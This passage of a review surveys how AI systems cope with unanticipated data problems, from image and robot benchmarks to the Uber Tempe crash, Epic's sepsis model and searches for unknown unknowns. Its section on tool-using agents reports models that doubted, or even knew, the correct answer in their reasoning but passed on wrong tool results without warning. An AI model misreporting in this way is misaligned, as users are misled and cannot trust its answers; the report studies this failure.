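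Models can also succeed in ways that people wouldn't. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still named it correctly, probably from the background. A model that recognises a boat by the water around it would do well on this test but might miss a boat on a trailer. Li and colleagues found only limited agreement between models and people about which pictures were hard, with scores between about 0.15 and 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A user therefore can't safely predict a model's mistakes from which pictures a person would find confusing.

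### Proving that a test is new

Li and colleagues write that the models have "likely never encountered" their distortions, but they can't be certain. The large model in the table trained on about two billion pictures, which would take a person more than 60 years to check at one per second without a break. Artists have also made photomosaics and glitch art for years, so the web must contain some pictures like two of the six distortions.

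A computer can search faster, but someone has to define what it should search for. Mayilvahanan and colleagues explained in 2023 that they did not try to remove every sketch from their data because it was unclear whether a tattoo, or a small drawing on a mug in an ordinary photograph, counts as one. The 2024 study used a labelling handbook to settle such cases, but still had to set aside a large group of ambiguous pictures. A distortion like "glitch" is even harder to define.

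Li and colleagues instead offer three kinds of indirect evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. The search easily found ImageNet-C's corruptions on the web, and models perform much worse on LAION-C. LAION-C is also further from LAION by a statistical measure that compares the features a network computes for two collections of pictures. The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

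The second kind of evidence is weak because a picture can be hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity. For example, even after fine-tuning on stickers, the large model was right on only about 14% of the pictures with the most stickers. The gain from fine-tuning is a better sign of unfamiliarity because it shows how much the model had to learn about a distortion. By that measure, vertical lines were quite new to the large model (a gain of 42 points) and the luminance checkerboard was not (10 points). The statistical distance is also imperfect evidence because it compares whole collections. It can be large even if LAION contains a few thousand mosaics, which might be enough to learn from.

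Li and colleagues also tested two commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averaged 54.1% and 50.2%. OpenAI and Google have not published the training data for these models, so outsiders can't inspect it as they can LAION, measure how far test images are from it, or retrain the models without certain pictures. If such a model does well on a strange distortion, outsiders can't tell whether it learned something general, was trained on the distortion by chance, or was trained on it because its developers anticipated it. The last two possibilities differ only in what the developers intended, which no test of the model can reveal.

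The longer a test is public, the more likely it is to end up in training data. LAION-C has been public since 2025, and any developer who has collected web pictures since then may have collected it. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it except for analysis, but the request doesn't affect automatic collection unless somebody filters the data. Testers can keep a test private or make a new one after the model's training has ended, but a new test can still closely resemble old data.

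Whether the training data happened to include scratches matters when a developer uses a system's success with a scratched lens as evidence that it will tolerate other strange distortions. It makes no difference to someone who only wants the system to work with a scratched lens.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot by turning camera images, a written instruction and usually the arm's reported position into the arm's next movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on very large collections of pictures and text, train it on large collections of robot recordings, and finish with a small number of demonstrations of the tasks at hand, as *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes. Tests of VLA models therefore show how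 far the broad early training helps with problems that are missing from the narrow final training.

Many of these tests use LIBERO, a simulated robot arm with 40 standard tasks. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven aspects of the tasks and tested ten models. Two of the models had these success rates:

| What changed | UniVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.2% | 85.5% |
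| Background | 80.0% | 67.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Lighting | 59.1% | 73.0% |
| Starting position of the arm | 50.3% | 24.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 34.3% | 70.3% |
| Image noise and blur | 25.3% | 75.8% |
| Camera viewpoint | 4.3% | 66.4% |

UniVLA failed more than 95% of the time with a new camera viewpoint, though a team that tested it only with new backgrounds might have considered it fairly robust. π0-FAST did worse than UniVLA on the standard tasks but far better with a new viewpoint, so success rates under normal conditions did not predict which model would do better after the viewpoint changed.

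Fei and colleagues conclude that varied training data consistently make these models more robust, citing π0-FAST and a related model, π0, as examples. Their results support this only in part, because π0 succeeded 94.2% of the time under normal conditions but 15.8% with a different camera viewpoint and 6.6% with a different starting position.

A model can also tolerate changes to an input because it makes little use of that input. This is apparently why rewording the instructions did relatively little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, another of the ten models. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and made similar swaps in other tasks, success fell almost to zero because the arm tended to carry out the original task.

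### Faults in the robot itself

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed the robot's hardware and setup. The benchmark has eleven faults, such as a bumped camera, a controller running at the wrong speed, and worn gripper pads. It tests them at five levels of severity, with 210 conditions in total across the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The researchers ran nine models, with 500 attempts per condition. For the eight models that completed every group, success fell from 93.2% with no fault to 76.7% at the middle severity and 50.9% at the highest.

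These averages depend on the severity levels the researchers chose. The mildest level, which includes a camera turned by 2 degrees, lowered success by only about 2 points. The highest level includes a camera turned by 25 degrees, which a technician would probably notice. The differences between faults are more informative. At the middle level, success was 44.8% when the main camera had moved to a new position and 93.1% when there was noise in the arm's reported position.

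The benchmark also let Cui and colleagues make a comparison much like the one Geirhos and colleagues made. The LIBERO-Plus team had trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on the changes in its own benchmark, so Cui and colleagues could test the same model design with and without that training.

| Fault | Without the extra training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Main camera turned | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Main camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% |
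| Wrist camera out of place | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Movements rotated by bad calibration | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Controller at the wrong speed | 66.1% | 65.3% |

The extra training helped with the main camera, which LIBERO-Plus had varied. It didn't help with bad calibration or a wrong controller speed, which don't change the camera images. It also didn't help with the wrist camera, although that fault is visible in the images, so the benefit didn't carry over even from one camera to another on the same robot.

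One model, X-VLA, coped with bad calibration without any special training, succeeding 96.8% of the time with that fault and 97.6% without it. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that this is because of what the model outputs. Most of the other models output small movements, such as "2 cm to the left", and the errors can add up if the calibration is wrong. X-VLA outputs the position that the hand should reach, so it can keep correcting the remaining error. If they are right, this design choice gave protection that more pictures would not have given. X-VLA succeeded only 29.5% of the time when the main camera had moved.

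π0.5 did better than its predecessor, π0, on ten of the eleven faults and averaged 84.6% across all eleven, compared with 75.2%. About half of that difference was present without any fault (96.9% against 91.9%). But when Tsagkas and colleagues taught π0.5 to rotate a carrot and move a banana with a real robot arm, it did both almost perfectly and then failed to rotate the banana. Although CLIP seems able to combine a familiar object with a familiar style, π0.5 could not combine a familiar object with a familiar skill after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute this to the small number of demonstrations, which makes it easy for a model to tie each skill to one object. Their own model, which is designed to keep skills and objects separate, could transfer skills to objects it hadn't practised on.

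### Two benchmarks that disagree

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models with 22 kinds of fault in the images, instructions, reported position, movements and surroundings. The models succeeded 79% to 97% of the time without faults and 40% to 63% with them.

Their results conflict with LIBERO-RIG's on the effect of noisy position readings. Cui and colleagues found that noise in the arm's reported position did no harm. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97.0% of the time on one group of tasks when its position reading was completely corrupted, apparently because it could see the arm in the images. Chen and colleagues found that noise in the hand's reported position cut the success rates of the seven models they tested, including OpenVLA-OFT, to between 29% and 51% of normal. When position readings were missing, at the strongest setting, OpenVLA-OFT's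 success rate fell to 7% of its normal level.

Both teams added the noise to the model's input, while the arm's controller still had the true position. The difference may come from the size of the noise or from how each team connected the models to the simulator. Until someone finds the cause, a developer can't conclude from either benchmark that a robot will tolerate a bad position sensor.

LIBERO-MOR also complicates the finding that OpenVLA-OFT ignores its instructions. The model kept only 0.4% of its normal success when the instruction contained distracting text, but about two thirds under other changes to the wording. If it ignored the instructions entirely, the distracting text would have made no difference.

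All three benchmarks are simulations, and LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR apply only one fault at a time. A real robot with a bent camera mount may well have bad calibration too.

### Language models with faulty information

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which call tools such as a search engine or a database and act on the results. A tool can fail with an error message, or it can return a wrong result that looks normal.

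*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with faulty tools. In 40 of these, the tool returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without any error code. Every agent did worst on this group. The best agent, which used a DeepSeek model, handled 29 of the 40 and 76 of the other 80. The weakest, which used a Llama model, handled 13 and 64. In one scenario, the agents had to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census. Three reported the old figure as current. The other two noticed the year and gave the latest figure.

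*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tests 14 models with three tools: web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model that acts as an assistant. The researchers replaced the tools' results with plausible but wrong ones. On average, the agents adopted more than a third of the wrong results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search.

Adopting a search result can be reasonable. People use search engines for facts they don't know, and a model with no other information has little reason to reject a plausible answer. Two other findings are harder to excuse, because the models had the information they needed to catch the fault. Agents often replaced correct answers they had given without the tool with wrong search results. In some cases the model's written reasoning included doubts about the result and even the right answer, but the agent still passed on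 the wrong one, usually without a warning.

Corrupted data can greatly reduce the success rate even of agents that are nearly perfect with clean data. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), data-analysis agents that used a GPT model completed 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when their tools worked. When the tools silently returned corrupted results, success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework around the model. The researchers also tested nine combinations of model and framework, and success on numerical tasks fell in all of them. Success on tasks about the meaning or structure of the data fell in eight and rose slightly in one, a Claude model in the AutoGen framework.

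An example in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) shows how specific the weakness can be. A model was asked for a total in dollars, but the problem gave no price. When the question included an irrelevant remark about where the seller was born, the model correctly replied that it couldn't determine the total. When the question included the words "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without pointing out that the original problem gave no price.

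That answer is defensible, because "given that" can mean "suppose". But in a similar test with questions about a text, some answers falsely attributed the invented figure to the text. A model, like the speed sensors' backup rule, can handle a missing value and still accept a wrong one.

These experiments show that current kinds of agents often accept bad data, but they provide less evidence about the cause than the image experiments do. Nobody trained two language models that differed only in whether their training data included outdated search results. Outdated and contradictory information is also common on the web, so the models' training data certainly included some. The models may fail because their training seldom rewarded them for questioning a tool's output, in which case training on more text wouldn't fix the problem by itself.

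## Field evidence: failures in use and developers' accounts

Unlike laboratory tests, reports of real failures can include problems no experimenter would have thought of. But nobody can rerun the event with different training data, and most of what outsiders know comes from investigators, customers or the developers. The main facts to look for in each case are what was wrong with the data, whether the developers had prepared for it, what the system did, who noticed and what changed afterwards.

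### A pedestrian whose classification kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's logs and reconstructed the last ten seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

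The car's software classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could infer from their movement that they were crossing, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions.

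| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
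| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system reported no sensor failure, and the radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it reclassified her, it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

By then, avoiding her required harder braking than the software was allowed to use. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The company told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. Afterwards, the software still couldn't prevent the collision within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and planned only a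 gradual slowdown. Uber's safeguard against false detections, a data problem it had anticipated, therefore made the car's late recognition of a real person more dangerous.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

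Uber knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks. Its operators practised for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and they told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians on public roads ("routinely" in one passage of the NTSB's report, "occasionally" in another). Yet the software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

The fleet's record on the route gave little warning of the crash. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and no test car had hit a pedestrian in autonomous mode. By the rule of three, that gives an upper bound of about 6 such collisions per 100,000 trips. But the record reflects the software and its human operators together, so it is weak evidence of how often the software alone would have failed. Each car carried two operators until autumn 2017, when Uber cut this to one, which let it run more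 cars. Much of the record may therefore come from a safer arrangement than the single operator used on the night of the crash.

A second system might have saved the woman. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also re-created the crash on a closed course, where the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's system might have compensated for the flaw in Uber's software even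 if Volvo's engineers didn't know about it.

Uber made several changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and braked at once in an emergency, even if it could only soften the impact. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and again put two people in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

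That simulation is good evidence that Uber repaired these particular faults, but not that its software would recognise other unusual road users. Uber also reported that braking immediately had not led to more false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

### Fallbacks that overloaded people

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines a Google system used at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and the system checked the pictures for eye disease. Its developers had anticipated poor photographs, and the system worked as they intended, refusing to judge any picture below a set quality. This is a form of the reject option, and it protects patients from a confident diagnosis based on a blurred picture.

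But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking pictures, and they could see no sign of disease in some of the rejected ones. Slow internet connections were another problem, since the system had to upload each image before processing it. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

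A rejection rate for images can also understate the share of patients affected. Suppose a clinic takes one picture of each eye, and each picture has a 20% chance of rejection. If the rejections are independent, 36% of patients have at least one rejected picture. If both pictures always fail together, for example because the room is too dark, the share is 20%. The true figure is probably in between.

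Google's researchers found the problem by visiting the clinics over eight months. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that they responded by changing the study's procedure instead of the model. Eye specialists now reviewed rejected pictures together with the patient's records, and the patient had to travel only if a specialist thought it necessary. This is the developer's own account, but it is more credible because it describes an embarrassing result.

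These problems don't show that the clinics would have been better off without the system. Beede and colleagues found that nurses had previously waited one to two weeks for a specialist's opinion on normal-looking pictures, and usually days for abnormal-looking ones. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study within Thailand's national screening programme, the system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5% of the 7,651 patients, but that figure combines disease, low visual acuity and ungradable images. A clinic deciding how many specialists it needs would want a separate count for ungradable images, which can't be worked out from the accuracy figure.

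Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and some of the cars stopped and blocked streets. Waymo described the cause in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers.

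If staff can answer 100 requests an hour and 20 arrive, few cars wait long. If 300 arrive, the backlog grows by 200 an hour, even though each car is following the same sensible rule. Waymo had evidently tested its cars at a traffic light without power, but had not prepared its staff for lights going out across a whole city. The company said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

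In both cases the developers anticipated the data issue in a single input but misjudged how often it would occur. To find this kind of gap, a team has to estimate how many inputs will need the fallback in the worst hour and check whether the people who handle them can keep up. Testing inputs one at a time won't reveal it.

### A sepsis alarm that relied on doctors' suspicions

Nurses in Thailand could see when the system rejected a picture, but hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model had no comparable sign that anything was wrong. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which uses their electronic records to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, which sells the record software, built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's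 *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

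At the alert level the researchers tested, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged hospitalisations therefore involved sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about 7% of all sepsis cases.

Part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's comes from what each counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model may have learned to predict those codes well, but that would not make it good at predicting when a patient becomes ill.

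Another likely cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the hospital's records later show that the patient had it. A model trained on thousands of such records learns that an antibiotic order strongly predicts sepsis. But the alarm is useful at nine in the morning, before the doctor suspects anything, when the record has no antibiotic order and is less complete than the data that made the model look accurate.

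The University of Michigan described a test of this in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). When researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatments or medical tests, the model did no better than chance. This is stronger evidence than the low AUC alone, because it shows when the model fails. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

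Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the versions in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The repair helped at all four, with the new version's AUC ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

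The new version still behaves differently from one hospital to the next. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more cases, although the software would appear to work normally.

Epic also found in its own testing that the new model's scores were unstable in the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet, so it recommended ignoring those scores. This is a sensible way to handle missing data, but it leaves many patients without the model's warnings. Depending on the health system, between 9.8% and 30.1% of encounters with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that first hour and without a blood count, and the AUCs above don't include them.

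Measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another validation of the new version, reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospitalisation counts once but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. At the prediction level, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that knew only the first figure would be badly prepared for the number of alarms.

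Other silent failures come from a broken data feed. Baylor, Breck and colleagues (2017), who built Google's machine-learning platform, give a first-hand example in *TFX*. The team behind the Google Play app store compared the data its model received in use with its training data from the same day, and found a few inputs that were always present in training and always missing in use. The store had kept working with slightly worse recommendations, so without that comparison nobody would have had a reason to look for a fault. Removing the discrepancy increased app installations from the store's main page by 2% in a live experiment.

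### What practitioners report

Few companies publish accounts like that one, so researchers have asked practitioners directly. The best-known study, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), is based on interviews with 53 people in India, the United States and several African countries who built AI for high-stakes uses such as health care, farming and conservation. It examines "data cascades", in which a data problem causes further problems, often much later.

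Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The researchers sorted the causes into four groups, and one person could report several:

| Cause | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Conditions in the physical world that the data did not reflect | 54.7% |
| Too little knowledge of the field in which the system would work | 43.4% |
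| Conflicting incentives, such as little reward for work on data | 32.1% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% |

The most common cause of these failures was that teams trained models on clean data and then used them where cameras moved, sensors aged and dirt collected. In one example, a drop of oil or water could blur a medical image, and a model could mistake the blur for cancer. Such problems could take two or three years to appear, and they almost always appeared after deployment.

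The 92% is a share of people, not of systems, so someone who had trouble with one project out of ten counts the same as someone who had trouble with all ten. The researchers also chose practitioners for their experience in high-stakes fields rather than at random, and people may be more likely to remember projects that went wrong. The study is good evidence that data cascades are a familiar part of the work, but it doesn't show how likely a given system is to have one.

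The interviews also suggest that teams overlook many problems for ordinary reasons. A nurse or a farmer could have told the developers about some of them, but nobody asked, or nobody wrote the answer down. Where employers reward new models more than careful data collection, an engineer who thinks of a dirty lens may have little reason to spend a month taking photos through one.

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *"We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production"*. The engineers examined failures in live use and added similar examples to their validation data, so that the next version would have to handle them. They also said that false alarms from data checks taught people to ignore the warnings.

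So these teams built their lists of anticipated issues largely from past failures. This is a reasonable use of limited time, since a problem that has occurred once is more likely to occur again than one somebody only imagined. But adding problems after they occur makes slow progress when there are very many rare faults, as Koopman argued about self-driving cars. The study's 18 interviews are enough to describe the practice in detail but not to establish how common it is.

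### Overlooked, or known and left out

Sorting failures like these into the four cases from the background section requires evidence of what someone knew beforehand, even though people often call them unforeseeable.

| Data issue | What people knew or did beforehand | Most likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Uber trained operators for it | Anticipated and accepted as a risk |
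| Tempe: changes of class that hid the pedestrian's movement | The NTSB describes no test for it | Unanticipated and uncovered |
| Thailand: one poor photograph | Google built a check for it | Anticipated and handled |
| Thailand: many poor photographs a day | Nurses knew the conditions, but the original procedure did not allow for them | Unanticipated and uncovered |
| San Francisco: one dark traffic light | Waymo had a rule for it | Anticipated and handled |
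| San Francisco: dark lights across the city | Waymo's staffing did not allow for it | Unanticipated and uncovered |
| Epic, first version: no treatment data before doctors act | Epic used antibiotics as an input anyway | Probably unanticipated and uncovered |
| Epic, second version: no blood count in the first hour | Epic advised hospitals to ignore the scores | Anticipated and accepted as a risk |
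| Google Play: inputs missing in use | The team found them only by comparing data sets | Unanticipated and uncovered |

Some of these entries are judgements. "Accepted" may be too generous for Tempe, because the NTSB found no adequate assessment of the risk, and the company may have left the weakness in place without anyone deciding to. Epic's model is proprietary, so its developers may have discussed the antibiotics problem and gone ahead for reasons outsiders don't know.

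Few of the unanticipated issues look like unknown unknowns. Photographers know about dim rooms, and power cuts are an ordinary part of city life. In most of these cases somebody had the relevant knowledge, but it didn't reach the requirements or the tests. The classification changes in Tempe are the best candidate for something nobody had imagined, because the failure arose from how several parts of the software interacted.

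Repeated failures are easier to judge. In May 2025 Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, covering the software in 1,212 of its cars. The cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers, and Waymo had identified 16 such collisions, none with injuries, between 2022 and the end of 2024. A chain across a driveway is thin and the road behind it looks clear, so the first collision may well have surprised the engineers, but the sixteenth can't have. By then the company either hadn't connected the collisions or hadn't finished the repair, which it installed across the fleet before the recall.

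Cost and time are better documented for safeguards, such as Uber's second operator, than for the data issues themselves. Uber switched off Volvo's braking because of radar interference. The interference was a real obstacle, but Uber's engineers fixed it after the crash by changing a radar frequency, so they could have done so earlier.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, can distort judgements about what developers should have foreseen. In an experiment reported in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even though he asked them to judge only from the other information. An investigator who knows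 that a woman pushing a bicycle died will likewise find it hard to judge how obvious that scenario was among the thousands that Uber's engineers could have tested.

The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence from before the event. The NTSB wrote that pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk should be an anticipated risk in a city, and it could point to Uber's own training course, which predated the crash. A claim that Uber should have tested with a person pushing a bicycle at night would need similar support, such as an earlier log in which the software had mistaken such a person for a vehicle.

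### Failures that leave no record

The table includes no unanticipated issues that a system tolerated because its varied training data happened to cover them. Such successes must occur, since image models cope with some very strange distortions in the laboratory, but nobody investigates when a car drives past an odd object without incident. If a system tolerated 99 of every 100 unanticipated issues, a collection of incident reports would contain only the remaining one, and someone who relied on those reports would conclude that the system never copes with unanticipated issues.

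Safeguards also hide failures. If the operator in Tempe had been watching the road, she would probably have braked, and the same software fault would have produced only a short entry in Uber's log. If operators catch 999 of every 1,000 such faults, there is one crash for every 1,000 faults, and the number of crashes depends as much on the operators' attention as on the software. For comparing two versions of the software, counting interventions is therefore better than counting crashes, as long as operators record them consistently.

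Other factors also affect which failures become public. A death brings in federal investigators, while a late diagnosis of sepsis can look like the normal course of the disease. Legal reporting duties differ between industries, and a company has little reason to publish a fault that only its own staff have seen. Discussions of AI failure therefore focus far more on road crashes than on missing inputs in an app store, though missing inputs may be much more common.

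The Epic study in Michigan avoids this problem because the researchers examined every eligible hospitalisation over about ten months, not just reported failures. They could therefore calculate that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. That rate applies to one health system, one alert level and one definition of sepsis. But it could not have been calculated from incident reports, however many were collected, because they would have left out the patients whom the model classified correctly.

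## Trials of methods for finding unanticipated issues and detecting them in use

Developers can look for data issues before they cause a failure in use. Before release, they can search for inputs that make the system fail. After release, they can run a monitor that flags unusual data. Researchers have tested both methods.

### Paying people to find errors

Random checks are a slow way to find rare errors. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost describe a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages so that companies can avoid advertising there. Suppose 0.1% of pages contain hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed, and about 1,000 of those pages would be harmless ones it had wrongly flagged.

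Reviewers can find errors faster by checking pages on which the classifier has low confidence, but this misses the errors the classifier makes with high confidence. Attenberg and colleagues call these errors unknown unknowns, a narrower meaning than Dietterich's. To find them, the researchers paid online workers one cent for every five web addresses submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong.

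The first two versions worked badly. In the first, workers could wait hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The second showed them the classifier's answer immediately, but many submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some workers also cheated. In the final version, the researchers gave each kind of error its own task and paid larger bonuses when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

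For comparison, students checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each range of classifier confidence. The adult-content classifier was wrong on 16% of these pages and on more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted. For the hate-speech classifier, the figures were 9% and 27%.

These percentages probably exaggerate the workers' efficiency. The workers saw the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so they could discard the pages it got right, while the students' figures include every page they checked. The kind of errors the workers found is better evidence. In a quarter of them, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless.

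A new classifier trained on some of the workers' pages did well on the rest, which showed that these errors also had something in common. It did poorly on the errors from the students' sample. The reverse was also true, so the two methods found largely different weaknesses.

### Guided search

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated the choice of cases for a person to check. In one experiment, they trained a model to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. The model could therefore classify every training picture correctly by colour alone. The researchers then searched a separate set of pictures for dogs that the model confidently labelled as cats.

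Their method first takes the pictures that the model labelled "cat" with more than 65% confidence and groups them by appearance and confidence. It then repeatedly picks a group, draws a random picture from it and asks a person for the correct label. Leaving out an adjustment for groups that are running out of pictures, it picks the group with the highest value of

$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

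where $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from group $i$ so far, $n_i$ the number of pictures checked in that group, and $t$ the total number checked. An error earns a reward of 1, minus a small charge for the person's time.

For example, ignoring the charge, suppose 20 checks in group A have found 8 errors and 2 checks in group B have found none. A's value is 0.40 + 0.56 = 0.96 and B's is 0 + 1.76 = 1.76, so the search tries B again because B has had so few checks. If B still has no errors after ten checks in total, its value drops to 0.82 while A's is 0.98, and the search returns to A.

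In the experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, the search checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs far more often than a group of white cats. When it could check 20% of the pictures, it did better than checking random pictures, those the model was least confident about, or those least like the training data. Performance was measured by "regret", the shortfall in reward compared with always choosing the best group. Regret is useful for comparing searches, but it doesn't show what share of the errors a search has missed.

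Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, point out that this reward is the same for a new kind of error as for a near-copy of one already found. When they recreated the experiment, even the best possible strategy under that reward began with five very similar pictures, mostly of tabby cats near a cage. They proposed scoring the whole set of discovered errors instead:

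$$U=\sum_{x} c(x)\,\max_{q\in S}\,\mathrm{sim}(x,q)$$

Here $S$ is the set of errors found, $c(x)$ is the model's confidence on picture $x$, and $\mathrm{sim}(x,q)$ measures how similar pictures $x$ and $q$ are. Another tabby near a cage adds almost nothing to this score, while an error in a new part of the collection can add a lot. Partly because they designed their search to maximise this score, it scored substantially higher than Lakkaraju and colleagues' kind of search. It still scored well below a search that was given the locations of all the errors in advance.

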